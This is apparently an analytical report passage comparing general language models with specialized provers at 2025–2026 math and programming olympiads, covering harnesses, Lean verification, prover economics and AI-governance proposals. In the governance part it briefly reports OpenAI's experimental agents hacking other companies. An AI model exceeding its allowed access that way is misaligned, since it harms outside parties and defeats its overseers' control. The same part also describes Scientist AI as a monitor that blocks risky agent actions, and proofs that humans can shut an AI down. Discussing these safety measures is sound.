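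| Version of Nemotron-3-Ultra | Accepted proofs, first round | Accepted proofs, eight rounds | All 30 problems, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Trained by imitation | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

The last column also counts the best available proof for each problem where the harness accepted none.

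Training by imitation doubled the first-round score, but after eight rounds the unchanged model scored nearly as high. Reinforcement learning kept a lead of 18 points in the last column, about 9% of the total. The problem set probably favored the trained versions, because it included ten problems that the unchanged model had failed to solve in an earlier run. A good harness can therefore make up for much of the lack of contest training, but it uses more computation on every problem.

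The trained versions were also useful because they solved different problems. Doubling the number of first-round proofs from the reinforcement-learning version raised the jury's marks from 135 to 139. Adding proofs from the imitation version instead, using about the same number of tokens, raised them to 159. AlphaGeometry 2 had similarly gained from combining differently trained models.

### The claims of a perfect score

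Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) each announced that their AI had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. Xiaohongshu said, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), that companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, had a fixed time to answer them without human help, and submitted their solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading.

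If that is right, these are the best AI results in the contest's history, and much better than NVIDIA's. But there is less evidence for them than for NVIDIA's. The Straits Times attributes both scores to the companies and quotes nobody from the IMO. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, also reports that the organizers graded both systems. The word "official" has been disputed since 2025, when IMO coordinators objected to how Google used it, and NVIDIA's claim of official grading also comes from the company itself. NVIDIA's claim is easier to believe because the company published its proofs and claims only 30 points.

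Neither result is much evidence yet about general and specialized systems, because without details of their training and harnesses, either system could be a general or an adapted model. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 is a language model, the lightest of a family of three, and that the company plans to release it openly. Once it is released, other people can test whether it is good at anything else. Huawei described its system, Celia, only as having comprehensive problem-solving abilities in several areas of mathematics.

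A perfect score may also have been easier for a machine in 2026 than in 2025. Seven of the 666 students achieved one in 2026. Almost no one solved Problem 6, a tiling problem, in 2025. In 2026, the six members of the US team earned 27 of 42 possible points on Problem 3 and 30 on Problem 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*. One very strong team is only a rough guide to difficulty, but neither problem stood out for its difficulty as the tiling problem had.

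Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran a more informal test. He gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and a system from Axiom Math, a startup that builds the formal prover AxiomProver. He reported that all four scored 42. Jurnalul reported that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, so the grader and one of the graded models came from the same company. Menlo Ventures has also invested in Anthropic, and NVIDIA found that model graders can be too generous on these problems. Das's test alone is weak evidence that any of the four produced a complete set of proofs, but other researchers tested some of the same models more carefully.

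### One harness, five models

In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five general models on the same six problems. They used each model through its developer's website, in its developer's coding agent, and in AutoFyn, a harness they had built.

AutoFyn works in rounds. The model starts each round in a new session, so that dead ends don't accumulate in one long conversation, and reads files that record what it has proved, what failed and what to try next. Copies of the model then plan, write and review proofs. The harness also uses programs to test specific claims. For example, if a proof claims that some quantity never exceeds 2n, a program can calculate it for small values of n and look for an exception. An exception refutes the claim, but the claim could still be false if the program doesn't find one.

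| Model | Developer's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The three weaker models gained the most, and all three moved from below the gold threshold of 29 to above it. Their figures are averages of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gain could easily be luck, and Claude Fable 5 already had full marks. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs with either agent.

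The same researchers also used AutoFyn to build a data-analysis agent and to find security flaws in widely used software. Because AutoFyn is not specific to contests, GLM-5.2 still counts as a general model here, even with the 11 points it gained using AutoFyn. However, Hasan and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the gains. The coding agents and AutoFyn differed in how long they ran, which tools they had and whether they could look things up, so AutoFyn may have succeeded partly by running longer.

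The grading was considerably better than in Das's test. A proof received 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any necessary step was unproved. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proof checked each run, so no model marked its own work. Three former IMO medalists reviewed those checks and could catch errors that models share. Reviewing the models' reports is less demanding than marking every proof from scratch, however, and the researchers had an interest in their own harness doing well. Even so, the results support Das's scores for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

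### Lean as a tool for general models

The formal provers also improved after 2025. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AxiomProver produced Lean proofs for all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. I count AxiomProver as a specialized system because it is built to write Lean proofs, but Axiom released the proofs without fully describing the system, which may rely heavily on a general model. Seed-Prover 1.5, the successor to ByteDance's 2025 entry, solved 581 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems written in Lean.

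By October 2026, a general model had passed both on the tests where they can be compared. Zhang and colleagues built a harness called HOA and ran GPT-5.6 Sol in it. They list these results:

| System | Kind | PutnamBench, of 672 | Lean-Eval, of 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in HOA | General model with a harness | 672 | 251 |
| AxiomProver | Specialized | not listed | 246 |
| Aristotle | Specialized | 672 | 162 |
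| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Specialized | 581 | not listed |
| Seed-Prover | Specialized | not listed | 156 |
| GPT-5.6, official result | General model | not listed | 112 |

Lean-Eval separates the systems better than PutnamBench because it contains research-level theorems. On Lean-Eval, GPT-5.6 without HOA solved fewer than half as many problems as AxiomProver, but with HOA it solved five more than AxiomProver. The entries had unequal computing budgets, and a different budget could eliminate that lead.

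In HOA, one copy of the model writes a Lean proof. A second copy, which is given the problem and the proof but not the first copy's reasoning, looks for mistakes and returns a list of corrections. The model can also search a library of facts proved in earlier runs. In one case, it proved a theorem in advanced algebra by combining three results from the library. Every finished proof must pass Comparator, a program that confirms the theorem is the one originally set, checks that the proof adds no forbidden assumptions, and runs Lean on it.

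GPT-5.6 Sol's biggest gain came from being able to use Lean. On 50 PutnamBench problems, it solved 3 when it had to write the proof without tools, 46 in OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, and all 50 in HOA. One misremembered library name can make a whole proof fail, but with Lean available, the model can read the error message and correct the name. Zhang and colleagues call these figures provisional. The effect also depended on the model, as Kimi K3 improved only from 1 to 4 with a coding agent but reached 47 with HOA.

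AlphaProof searched for proofs one Lean command at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol runs Lean like any other program and can plan the proof in English first.

The same researchers tested several models on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, using formal statements published by Axiom and giving no partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six even in the ordinary coding agent. Kimi K3 solved four in the coding agent and all six in HOA, while GLM-5.3 improved from two to four and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at four. Because the tests took place after the contest, Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that some models had seen the problems or solutions in training. But Lean accepted the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on a grader's leniency. The GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 results are the best available evidence that a general model can solve all six problems, although writing Lean proofs from prepared formal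 statements is a different task from the one the students faced.

### What a checked proof still adds

HOA received its problems already translated into Lean, but *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from ordinary English. One language model solves the problem in prose, a second turns the question and proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third judges whether the statement matches the original. A prover then tries to prove the Lean statement, using the prose solution as a plan. If Lean rejects the proof, the judge decides whether the error is in the Lean code or the mathematics. In one example, the prose solution gave π⁷ when the answer was π⁶. The proof failed, the judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the first model reworked the problem.

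Magenta's usual prover and translator are specialized models. When the researchers replaced both with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, the system still scored 100% on three fairly easy contests with short numerical answers.

Leang and colleagues also report that Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO using a model with only 7 billion parameters for the prose reasoning. Other parts of the system use much larger models, so the result doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve the problems alone. It is also less secure than HOA's result, because Magenta itself wrote the formal statements it proved.

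Mistakes in a formal statement can be easy to miss. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts this:

`example (a b : ℕ) (h : a < b) : a - b = 0 := by omega`

The line appears to claim that if a is less than b, their difference is zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A translator that made this mistake could turn a hard problem into an easy one. Magenta relies on its judge to catch such errors. The researchers call the result a "soft certificate" because Lean guarantees the proof but only a language model has checked the statement.

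Even so, a formal proof greatly reduces what people have to check. An olympiad proof may be several pages long, but with Lean a mathematician needs to read only the statement, which may be a few lines. The false claim about grid columns that passed all 24 of Nemotron's judgments would not have passed Lean. This matters more in research, where a proof can be far longer and only a handful of people may be qualified to read it. Zhang and colleagues cite a recent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI's system formalized in Lean.

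A buyer who needs this guarantee no longer has to choose a specialized prover. The guarantee comes from Lean's small checking program, which checks proofs from GPT-5.6 Sol and AxiomProver in the same way. Lean is itself a narrow tool, and general models have made it more useful by writing the formal proofs that people found too laborious to write.

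## Whether narrow systems can still compete

Now that general models can write checked proofs too, a company that builds a narrow system has to offer lower prices, better results or something a general model can't do. It also has to recover its costs before the next general model comes out.

### Why general models are hard to beat

The developer of a general model spreads the cost of training across programmers, lawyers, students and mathematicians, while the developer of a theorem prover must recover it all from people who need theorems. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu says it was important that everything the team did for its olympiad project also be "useful for the bigger goal of building AGI" and for making better models for users. If training on proofs also makes a model better at finding mistakes in code, customers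 who pay for coding cover much of the cost of that training.

General models have caught up quickly. OpenAI's o3 overtook o1-ioi in about five months, and Gemini overtook AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in a year.

Google already owned the best specialized system, but in 2025 it entered an adapted version of Gemini instead. Luong and Lockhart say that work on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry continues, and they expect agents that combine natural language with formally verified reasoning to become "invaluable tools". They credit Trieu Trinh and Yuri Chervonyi, who were each first author on one of the two AlphaGeometry papers, among the contributors to Gemini's entry, so some of what Google learned from its specialized systems probably carried over.

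Several writers saw the 2025 results as a victory for general methods. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the 2024 entry more specialized and says the companies' 2025 methods matter more than their scores, because they used "general purpose LLMs without tools". It expects large gains in other kinds of reasoning. Alexander Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, had also credited general methods. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus objects that neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier language models, so outsiders had to take the claims on trust.

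Marcus's objection has since weakened somewhat. By 2026, outside researchers were getting full marks on IMO problems from general models that the public also used for other work, so people can check those models' range for themselves. But the training data is still secret, and a large part of it may be mathematics. None of these writers compares what a general model and a specialized one would cost a buyer, and whether narrow systems can compete depends on that comparison.

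### When a specialist pays for itself

Call a specialized system or an adapted model a *specialist*, since both require spending beyond the price of a general model. A specialist pays for itself if

A × T > B + M × T.

A specialized system recovers its costs if AT ≥ B + MT, where A is the yearly value, in money, of its advantage over the best general model, T is the number of years before a general model catches up, B is the cost of building the system, and M is the yearly cost of maintaining it. It therefore needs a lead of at least B / (A − M) years. If A is no larger than M, it never recovers its costs.

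The numbers in this example are invented. A firm has to check 200,000 small circuit designs a year. A general model charges $10 per design and settles 70% of them. A specialized prover costs $4 per design to run and settles 80%, and each settled design is worth $40 to the firm. The prover saves $6 per design in running costs and gains another $4 by settling more of them, which comes to $2 million a year. The prover costs $2 million to build and $0.5 million a year to maintain, so the firm breaks even if the prover keeps these advantages for 16 months.

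| Invented case | Yearly advantage, $ million | Lead | Total advantage | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 2.0 | 2 years | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Shorter lead | 2.0 | 1 year | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead as short as o1-ioi's | 2.0 | 5 months | 0.8 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| Guarantee required, and only the prover can give it | 8.0 | 1 year | 8.0 | 2.5 | +5.5 |
| Guarantee required, and the general model can also give it | 2.6 | 1 year | 2.6 | 2.5 | +0.1 |

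In the fourth case, the firm's customers insist on being certain that each answer is correct. The prover's answers come with a formal proof, but an engineer has to check each of the general model's answers, which costs $30. That raises the prover's advantage from $10 to $40 per design, and a one-year lead is now more than enough. In the last case, the general model can also write formal proofs, for an extra $3 per design, and nearly all of the profit disappears.

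The number of tasks matters as much as the lead. With 50,000 designs a year instead of 200,000, the original advantage would be worth $0.5 million a year. That would cover only maintenance, so the firm would never recover the cost of building the prover.

A general model may also match the prover's quality before it matches its price. Suppose that after a year the general model settles 80% of the designs but still costs $10. The prover still saves the firm $6, or $1.2 million a year, and the firm recovers its remaining loss on the prover about nine months later. The firm would therefore have good reason to keep the prover, even though the two systems would be level on a contest score.

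The contest record suggests leads of five months to a year, which would be too short in the basic example. But those leads are gaps between published results, and nobody was selling o1-ioi or AlphaProof to customers during them. The record also contains very little information about A and B, because almost no developers have published the cost of building a contest system or of solving a problem with it.

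### Provers that have kept up

Specialized provers are still close to the best general models. Aristotle ties GPT-5.6 Sol on PutnamBench. On Lean-Eval, AxiomProver is just behind GPT-5.6 Sol running in a harness.

A specialized prover that only matches a general model's results has no advantage unless it is also cheaper, and there are no published prices per theorem to compare. The harness is also easier to copy than the prover, because it needs no further training and works with several models. A company can keep much of its harness when a better model comes out.

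The provers originally led because their developers were the first to solve the problem of training systems to write rigorous proofs. Epoch AI pointed out before the 2025 IMO that AlphaProof wrote such proofs by design, while language models had trained mostly on short answers. Developers of general models have since solved that problem too. A specialized system that has private data, or that handles inputs general models can't read, might keep its lead for longer.

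### Small models that are cheap to run

Specialized models have a better chance where running costs matter. NVIDIA's contest training helped its small Nano model far more than the much larger Ultra. Ficek and colleagues conclude that a little training on a strong model can work better than extensive training on a weak one when model size and running costs are not the main concern. Running costs do matter to the firm with 200,000 circuit designs, since it pays for every run.

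*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) observes that companies were already distilling large models into smaller, more specialized ones because the large models were expensive to run. Distilling means training a small model on a large one's answers, which is how NVIDIA trained Nano.

Small general models are improving too. Ficek and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer general model that uses about as many parameters per token as Nano. It scored 40.8% on the 2025 IOI without any contest training from NVIDIA. That is about 70% of the way from Nano's score before contest training to its score after, though on the ICPC problems Qwen got less than halfway.

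NVIDIA could respond by giving the newer model the same training. Retraining every new general model works only if each round is cheap. There is some evidence that it can be, since most of Nano's improvement came from the first of its three passes through the training examples. If the circuit firm could adapt a new general model for $0.3 million instead of building a prover for $2 million, it would break even after about ten weeks, so even a five-month lead would be profitable.

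This is the contest record's most convincing commercial case for specialized systems, but it applies only to buyers with many similar tasks and a reliable way to score the answers. Ficek and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

### Buyers who need a guarantee

A checked proof is more useful than a plausible one when mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose a pacemaker's program must never let more than two seconds pass without a heartbeat. A language model could read the code and report that it looks safe, and it might be right 99 times out of 100. A formal proof would cover every possible sequence of inputs, including ones no tester had thought of.

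Aguirre wants a similar standard for AI systems themselves. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. Engineers already publish such figures, including the average time between failures, for other dangerous machines. He suggests proving properties of the software around an AI, for example that a human can shut the AI down. People can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI-written proofs to make it possible for much more complex ones.

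If buyers start demanding such proofs, they will need more proof checkers but not necessarily specialized provers, since general models can use the same checkers. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters to the prover's owner.

General models may have an advantage here, because someone has to turn the requirement into a precise statement before anyone can prove it. For example, "a human can shut it down" doesn't specify which human, how quickly, or whether this includes copies on other computers. Making it precise takes knowledge of the system and of what people mean by the words. AlphaProof needed Gemini for the same kind of translation.

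### Work that is hard to grade

Contest answers can be graded quickly and clearly, unlike much valuable work. One member of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, while they are more likely to disagree about a poem. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a machine-learning conference keynote, the speaker complains that the public takes benchmark gains to mean AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs. The speaker's research group at Princeton studies the other factors that determine whether people can use an agent in practice.

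This is a good reason not to assume that a model with an olympiad gold will also run a business well, but a weaker reason to expect specialized systems to stay competitive. AlphaProof, o1-ioi and Nano-CC all learned from automatic scores, so a task without such scores is hard for specialized systems too. A general model can at least draw on what people have written about similar work.

Specialized systems look strongest where success is easy to measure but the necessary knowledge isn't in ordinary text. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay on the Keep The Future Human website, gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so a company could build a thousand such systems with about 1% of GPT-4's computation.

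General models should catch up with specialized systems sooner at olympiads than at predicting protein structures, because people have written a great deal about mathematics and programming, and developers want their general models to be good at both for reasons besides contests. No contest covered here includes a task like AlphaFold's, so the results may make specialized systems look weaker than they are in other fields.

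However, some tasks are less narrow than they look. Aguirre points out that fairly small AI systems can drive a car with reasonable reliability, but that driving as safely as people expect takes extensive knowledge of the real world. For instance, a driver may have to work out why a man in a reflective jacket is waving at traffic. A specialized system that needs this much knowledge loses much of the cost advantage of being narrow.

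### Specialists that depend on general models

Even a profitable specialized system may disappoint people who hoped to avoid general AI, because developers now build most such systems with the help of general models. AlphaProof trained on problems that Gemini had translated. NVIDIA built its two competitive programming models by training general models on the answers of other general models. Ficek and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b to write trial solutions to their training problems, and these exposed missing files and faulty tests.

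Ultra did better with a stronger teacher, but it still trailed that teacher on single attempts. Specialists trained this way will tend to improve as the best general models do, while remaining behind them. If general models stopped improving, the specialists' progress would soon slow too.

Narrow systems can get around this limit. AlphaProof learned from its own checked proofs, and the original AlphaGeometry learned from theorems that its deduction engine had generated, so neither had to learn how to prove things from a general model. But both methods need a checker that almost never makes mistakes, and few kinds of work have one.

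Specialized systems' dependence on general models is less damaging if the general models that already exist are enough to build on. Society could then stop building more powerful general models and still get better specialized systems. Aguirre imagines a developer with a fixed computing budget spending half on a general model and half on training that model for a narrower range of tasks. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that refining GPT-4 and its contemporaries, without building anything larger, could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth.

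Webb's estimate is only an opinion, and the contest record shows a drawback to stopping at that point. GPT-4 solved none of AlphaGeometry's test problems by itself, and a company with only GPT-4 as a teacher model in 2026 could not have trained anything like Ultra-CC by NVIDIA's method.

Narrow systems that depend on general language models as teachers cannot make those models unnecessary. This dependence is weaker evidence against the claim that nobody needs to build general planners, because Nano's teacher had to solve programming problems and write down its reasoning, but NVIDIA never needed it to pursue a goal in the outside world.

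### Proposals that change the rules

A profitable specialized system wouldn't stop anyone from building a general agent, because the potential reward is much larger than the market for proving theorems or checking circuits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has invested in it so far. The main proposals for narrower or less agentic AI therefore rely on laws rather than on customers preferring the safer product.

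Aguirre's proposal is the most detailed. He describes dangerous AI as combining high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow, so he counts it among the less worrying systems. He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans, at least until people know how to control them.

He would enforce this with limits on computation, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Governments could monitor these limits because few companies make the necessary hardware, and a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless. A developer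 could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or had good enough safety guarantees. Regulators would also license the more capable systems in tiers.

These rules would change the numbers in the cost model. If liability added $5 to the price of each design a general agent checked, the prover's yearly advantage would rise from $2 million to $3 million, and the prover would break even after about 10 months instead of 16. Aguirre makes a similar point about systems built from several understandable parts, which take more engineering than one huge network. He says limits on computation would make "the safer, more transparent path also the more practical one".

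But his rules don't particularly favor narrow systems. A general model that only answers questions could qualify as passive and avoid the extra liability, so it could still replace a specialized prover. His limit on running speed wouldn't have affected the contests much either. By his rule of thumb, the 760 processors that NVIDIA used at the 2026 IOI would have run at about a tenth of the limit.

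The limits may also not stay effective for long. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, after five years a developer could do within the limit what once took nearly 100 times as much computation. He accepts that regulators would then have to tighten the limits or regulate risks and capabilities directly.

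The physicist Max Tegmark made a simpler proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". This definition depends on control rather than generality, so it could include a general model and exclude a narrow one. Under his proposal, governments would approve AI products as they do medicines and aircraft, and the makers of riskier products would have to quantify the risk. For example, regulators require jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Nobody can yet give such a figure for artificial general intelligence, so its developers could not deploy it until they had learned to control it.

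Tegmark's proposal would keep general agents off the market, so tools would not have to outsell them. But it depends on governments believing that they would lose little by waiting. He argues that the United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, because nobody wins a race to build an uncontrollable system. He also argues that tools can deliver nearly everything people currently want from AI. A government that expected to control its own agents would have less reason to agree. Tegmark was still arguing for regulation in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its experimental agents had hacked other companies. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he calls the incident a "canary in the coal mine".

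Bengio and colleagues propose a general system, "Scientist AI," with one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that answers questions by estimating probabilities. It would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It could plan research by comparing the predictions of rival theories. If one theory predicted a 90% chance that a drug would shrink a tumor and another predicted 10%, a trial would be a good way to choose between them. Human scientists would decide whether to run it.

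They expect it to help scientists, support safer research on more powerful AI, and act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. It wouldn't have to compete with agents in this role, since companies would use the two together. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio even presents the work as a possible path to building safe agents.

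General models' success at olympiads therefore doesn't count against Scientist AI, which is meant to have broad knowledge. But a system that doesn't act may not be able to keep up with systems that do. Gwern argued that agents learn more because they choose their own data and experiments, while Bengio and colleagues think that probabilistic predictions can guide experiments well enough. Their paper is a research plan, so it doesn't test this. They also concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, which is one reason they want legal safeguards as well as technical ones.

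Bengio and colleagues say that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems over the safer design, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. If Scientist AI were much less useful than agents, each country would give up more by keeping such an agreement and would have more reason to break it.

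## Whether the winning models are general planners

Laws that restrict general agents would need a way to distinguish them from systems that only solve hard problems. The contest winners are difficult to classify because several of them also work as agents for paying customers, though in the contests each one searched for answers to problems that someone else had set.

### What each system searched

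Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent, and it is one in the reinforcement learning sense, since it observes a state, acts and receives a reward. But its only actions are Lean tactics. Although the researchers describe the range of possible tactics as open-ended, because a tactic can be almost any text, a tactic can only change what remains to be proved.

o1-ioi's harness searched a pool of finished programs for the ones worth submitting. A reasoning model searches over lines of argument without a separate search program. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, reinforcement learning taught o1 to break a task into parts and try other approaches when one fails. If a proof by induction gets stuck, the model can propose a proof by contradiction in its next sentence.

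| System | What it chooses | What tests the choice | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | An extra point in a figure | The deduction engine | The engine reaches the theorem |
| AlphaProof | A Lean tactic | Lean | Nothing remains to be proved |
| o1-ioi's harness | A finished program | Generated tests, then the IOI's grader | Points on a subtask |
| Reasoning model at the IMO | The next step of an argument | The model's own later reasoning | A proof that graders accept |
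| Agent with tools | A command, message or purchase | Whatever the action affects | Whatever the user wanted |

AlphaProof searches only over proof steps in Lean, so it can't consider actions outside the proof. A language model's chain of thought can contain any sentence, including a plan to look up the answer. At the IMO, the question, the model's training and its lack of tools kept its reasoning on mathematics.

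How much a system searches is also hard to judge from the software around its network. Late in training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of tree search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more steps. The network had learned to make good choices that once required a long search. A model with no visible search procedure may therefore still be a capable planner.

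### Goals inside the problem

Success in every contest depended only on the answer. No system needed to raise money, persuade anyone or get more computers, so the contests are no evidence that hard problems require open-ended plan search. Hubert and colleagues write that olympiads are "not open-ended themselves".

A general model might still have drawn on broader planning skills to win. During AtCoder's seven-hour algorithm final in 2026, OpenAI's system failed several times on two problems and solved them hours later. Deciding when to give up on an approach and how to divide the remaining time would be useful in running a project as well as in a contest. But the model didn't have to plan anything beyond the contest, so the results can't show whether it would use the same abilities for both.

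We also can't credit the systems with restraint for not looking up answers, because OpenAI's models had no internet access at the 2025 IMO or in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final.

Contest organizers also choose problems that a person can finish in a few hours at a desk. Developing a drug involves experiments, suppliers and patients, and Yudkowsky argued to Ngo that designing an experiment is already planning. The contest results are evidence about hard problems with a clear question and a way to check the answer. Many such problems exist outside contests, but they are not most of the work people want done.

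### Strategies that nobody designed

The main reason for caution is that developers of general models don't choose the strategies their models learn. OpenAI's o3, for example, learned during training to check its own programs. A model trained on longer tasks with more tools could learn other useful strategies in the same way, and some of them might involve acting on the world.

OpenAI also tested the same line of models on ordinary software work. One test, HackerRank Astra, has 65 projects that resemble real development tasks. They involve several files and have no public tests for a harness to exploit. OpenAI reports that the share completed on the first attempt improved by 9.98% from GPT-4o to o1-preview and by another 3.03% from o1-preview to o1, which completed 63.92%. The models therefore improved on more than contest problems. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the training consisted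 of contest problems, so the comparison can't show that learning to win contests makes a model better at other work.

By 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had earned full or nearly full marks on IMO problems when Hasan and colleagues ran them in the coding agents that their developers offer to customers. These models are general agents in the sense that matters to a regulator. It's less clear whether training on mathematics and code helped make them general agents.

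### Does training on mathematics carry over?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while another received a reward whenever its final answer was correct.

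| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

To summarize results like these, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

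index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

A rise from 40 to 50 is a relative gain of 25%. The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tests, which suggests that about four fifths of its improvement in mathematics carried over to those tests.

Most of that figure comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train the same model on Huan and colleagues' problems and measured a much smaller rise on the planning test, from 54.3 to 66.1. The two groups' scores for the untrained model nearly agree in science and programming, so the difference in their planning scores probably reflects how they posed or marked the questions. Replacing the original planning scores with Cheng and colleagues'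 lowers the index from about 80 to about 14.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same problems, and on two of the most relevant tests it moved the opposite way:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its planning score rose further, to 72.1, but its tool-use score slipped to 20.6. If mathematics simply taught models to plan, one would expect both models to improve on both tests.

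They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. In a simplified version of their theory, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task becomes

P(works and rewarded) / P(rewarded),

where both probabilities describe the model before training, and "rewarded" means that the strategy was the best supported by similar training problems. Suppose a model chooses among strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, and mathematics training rewards A and B. On a new task where only A works, the model's chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 20/40, or 50%. On a task where only C works, the chance falls from 60% to zero. Real training is less extreme, but the same training can plainly help with one task and harm another.

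A comparison of Qwen's solutions before and after training fits this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model, though a larger sample might have included it.

Other experiments found that the gains depend on what the model already knows. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its science score rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, and its score on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars rose from 21.3% to 30.3%. Training on the puzzles themselves raised the logic score to 97.7%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which mathematics, programming and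 science benefit from training in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables gain little. Both papers suggest this is because the pretraining data covered mathematics, programming and science far better.

Mathematics training doesn't always help even with programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often reduced coding performance, while *ROSS* (2026) describes a newer Qwen model that improved at both coding and instruction-following after further training on mathematics.

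If reinforcement learning largely brings out what a model has already learned from its training text, it should do less to turn a pure theorem prover into a planner than it does for a general model. Mathematics training might help a general model use what it has learned about companies, computers and people, but a prover trained only on formal mathematics has no such knowledge. None of these experiments started with a prover, however, so this remains an inference.

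### From answering questions to taking actions

A model can answer questions about plans without being able to carry one out. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base 100 rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then tested it on two benchmarks that require a series of actions: ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

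| Training | ALFWorld success, % | WebShop score, % | WebShop success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
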